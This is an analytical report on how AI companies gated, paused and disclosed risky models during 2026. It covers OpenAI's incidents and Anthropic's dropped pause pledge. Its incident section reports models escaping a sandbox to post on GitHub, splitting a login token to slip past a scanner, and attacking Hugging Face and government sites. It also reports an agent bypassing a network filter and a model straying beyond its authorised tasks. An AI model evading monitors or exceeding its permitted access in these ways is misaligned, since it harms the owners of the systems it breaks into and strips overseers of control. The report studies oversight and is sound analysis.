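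OpenAI was late to set a firm gate on internal use of its models. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models released outside the company, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. During the summer, OpenAI added a compulsory test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) before wider internal use of its Astra model, according to the company's *AI policy window*. By November, a model needed one safety review before internal use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the company can apparently make some of them without it.

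Commercial pressure is easiest to see at the last step. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and announcing a delay could lower the share price. But commercial pressure can also affect earlier steps without anyone ordering a cover-up. If a launch date leaves the test team three weeks instead of six, the model will probably score lower on dangerous tasks and look safer to the committee.

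### What the written frameworks promise

A company's published framework should at least let outsiders see when the company has broken its own rules. In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It backed each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

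| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies fall furthest short on governance, which is probably also the easiest part to fix, because appointing a risk officer or giving internal auditors access requires no new science. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and didn't make clear who could veto a launch. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

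SaferAI scored the companies' written frameworks, so its scores don't measure how carefully the companies test or whether they follow those frameworks. SaferAI staff also helped write the benchmark, and another assessor might weight the criteria differently. The low scores do show that the frameworks gave outsiders little to hold the companies to.

California's SB 53 may encourage vague commitments, because its fines also apply when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise to pause when a model completes 40 hacking tasks is much easier to violate than a promise to consider appropriate measures.

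### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version dates to September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Successive versions set the safeguards required at each level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind capabilities.

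Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, without a significant lead over a competitor, the company would no longer pause. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

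Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years with the policy and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The main argument for dropping the pause is that it achieves little if everyone else carries on. If Heron's developer stops for six months and two rivals with weaker safeguards don't, customers will move to those rivals, and the world will get similar capabilities with less protection. This argument is strong if the rivals are close behind, but weaker if a public pause would persuade a government or another company to act, or if the leader's own model is the main danger.

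*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it couldn't back out of. A critic on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself, but he preferred an open retreat from its commitments to a quiet one just before a launch.

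The old pledge was weak because the executives who might want to break it could also rewrite it, and only the embarrassment of retreating discouraged them from doing so. Suppose Heron's developer loses $250 million for each month of delay, and a public retreat would cost it $300 million in lost staff and trust. It would keep its promise if the pause lasted less than about five weeks and rewrite it if the pause were longer. The new condition is even harder for outsiders to check because it depends on how good competitors' unreleased models are, which Anthropic judges for itself.

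Dropping an automatic pause could make reports inside the company more truthful. If a score of 40 will stop the company for months, testers and their managers have a strong incentive to doubt the score and run the test again. They have less incentive to do so if the score leads only to a discussion. But an honest report is less useful if the board can read it and launch anyway.

### Bad results in 2026

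OpenAI did not drop any such pledge in 2026, and it stopped or delayed work several times. The public learned of the problems behind those stops and delays in different ways.

| What happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned, and from whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-running model evaded its controls | Weeks before 20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI | Internal use |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Testing |
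| Astra might have Critical hacking ability | 6 August | 7 August, from OpenAI | Development, before release |
| An agent reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI | Training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its authorised tasks | By 28 September | 28 September, from the Wall Street Journal | Before general release |

In May, OpenAI announced that its long-running model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. But when employees used the model under monitoring, it did things that the company's tests hadn't revealed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). For one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the chat service Slack, although the public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment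 meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could follow a whole session and stop it.

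The limited stage worked here, because use revealed a problem while few people had access, and OpenAI withdrew the model. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It gave no counts, and replaying known failures can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. OpenAI judged the actions the safeguards missed to be "low-severity", including an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without good reason.

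### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a whole new kind of attack from a general instruction. On 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day and said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

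Treating a model as dangerous when tests "cannot rule out" danger gives its developer a reason to test well, because a cursory test won't clear the model. If the model were treated as dangerous only after a test proved it, a cursory test would help it pass. In the earlier example, a low score left a 5% chance that the model was dangerous after a thorough test and a 38% chance after a cursory one. A committee that required a chance below 10% would clear the model only after the thorough test.

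The delays were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this part of training, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A two-week delay would cost Heron's developer about $115 million.

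On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. The company planned a broad release but limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders planned for later. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten independent tricks would have about a 60% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the filters and account checks behind them.

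OpenAI also planted decoy targets to see whether the models would try to break into surrounding systems. The predecessor tried in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give the number of tests, and zero attempts in 50 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Astra may also have made no attempts because it recognized the decoys.

OpenAI reported the Astra finding quickly, but had less reason than usual to hide it. Exceptional hacking ability helps sell a model to companies that defend networks, and users would probably have noticed the ability soon after release. The restriction also left most of the product on sale.

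OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This is the best evidence that a company's own gate can stop a product, because OpenAI had already paid for most of the work and general release was the next step, though a model that exceeds its instructions is also harder to advertise. If OpenAI later releases the model, outsiders would need both its score and the pass mark to tell whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

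### Late and disputed reports

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On the same day it reached that conclusion, OpenAI published its account of how monitoring had caught the long-running model.

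The attack came from agents taking a hacking test. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had missed some other runs in which models used tools. Rewards for truthful reporting would have done little here, because OpenAI didn't yet know what it had to report.

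News accounts disagreed about what prompted OpenAI's September pause in training. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, which would mean the company took weeks to respond. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) followed OpenAI's report that the trigger was an agent bypassing a network filter on 20 September, which would mean the company responded within days.

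Australia's government learned only after a delay that an AI system had gained access to its Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Such a delay can do more harm than a late report to a regulator, because the hacked system's owner needs the warning to fix the vulnerability and find out what the intruder accessed. The AI laws in California, New York and the EU set deadlines for telling their own authorities, so a developer could meet all of them without telling a foreign victim.

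In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims. Some of the 80 incidents may be trivial or already public, but 80 is far more than the handful in the table.

### Safety cases before training continues

Most of the failures in the table happened before general release, two of them during training or testing. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases but called that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

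Buhl and colleagues had already counted training among the activities a developer should be able to justify. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases normally concern deployment. A safety case for training is harder to write because the model keeps changing, so the developer has to argue mainly that its sandboxes and monitors will keep working whatever the model becomes.

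The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would:

- clean the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating
- stop a run if the model recognizes tests too often
- use saved versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes
- keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts
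- store transcripts of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

The last item would help a reviewer most, because whoever writes the safety case couldn't later remove a bad run from the record.

OpenAI has since built part of this into its computers. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. The software that runs the model requests authorization from a central service called Control Room before it produces output. Staff or an automated monitor can cut off a job within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, the models it controls stop. This makes the gate hard to skip but doesn't improve the safety case, which OpenAI's own staff still write and approve.

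Stopping a training run partway costs the developer less than rejecting the finished model. If Heron's run were divided into ten equal parts, with a review after each, stopping after the third would cost the developer $2.3 billion instead of the full $3 billion.

A bad result hidden early also has to get past more reviews. Suppose each later review independently has a 5% chance of finding a result that the developer has hidden. The chance that a hidden result comes out during the run is then 37% if it was hidden at the first review, 23% at the fifth, and 19% at the sixth, which is just below the 20% needed to make reporting worthwhile in the earlier example. The gates near the end of training therefore need the strongest checks. Because no customers use the model during training, detection depends almost entirely on logs and the people who inspect them.

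A company that stops a run still falls behind its rivals, the problem that led Anthropic to change its policy. OpenAI urged Congress in September to set national requirements for testing, independent assessment and incident reports, as The Star reported. By December it had also called for shared thresholds that no laboratory could pass without showing that its safeguards worked, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a company would pass it. A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of an honest admission, because rivals would have to meet the same standard, but only if each company could check that the others were following it.

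### Why the record gives no rate of honesty

Most of these cases involve OpenAI, which may have had more failures than its competitors or disclosed more of them. Outsiders learn of a failure only if the company discloses it, a victim notices it, or a journalist or prosecutor finds it.

Suppose two companies each publish five bad results, but the first had only five and the second had fifty. Their public records look the same, even though the second withheld 90% of its bad results. A third company that had ten bad results and published them all would look worse than either.

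A reviewer could estimate how often a developer reports the results it should by having outside evaluators sample complete logs. The evaluators would need to choose the training and test runs themselves, at random. If they found 20 results that the developer should have reported, and 15 of those had reached the safety committee, the reporting rate would be about 75%, with a plausible range from 51% to 91%. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November don't have the employee-level access it had promised.
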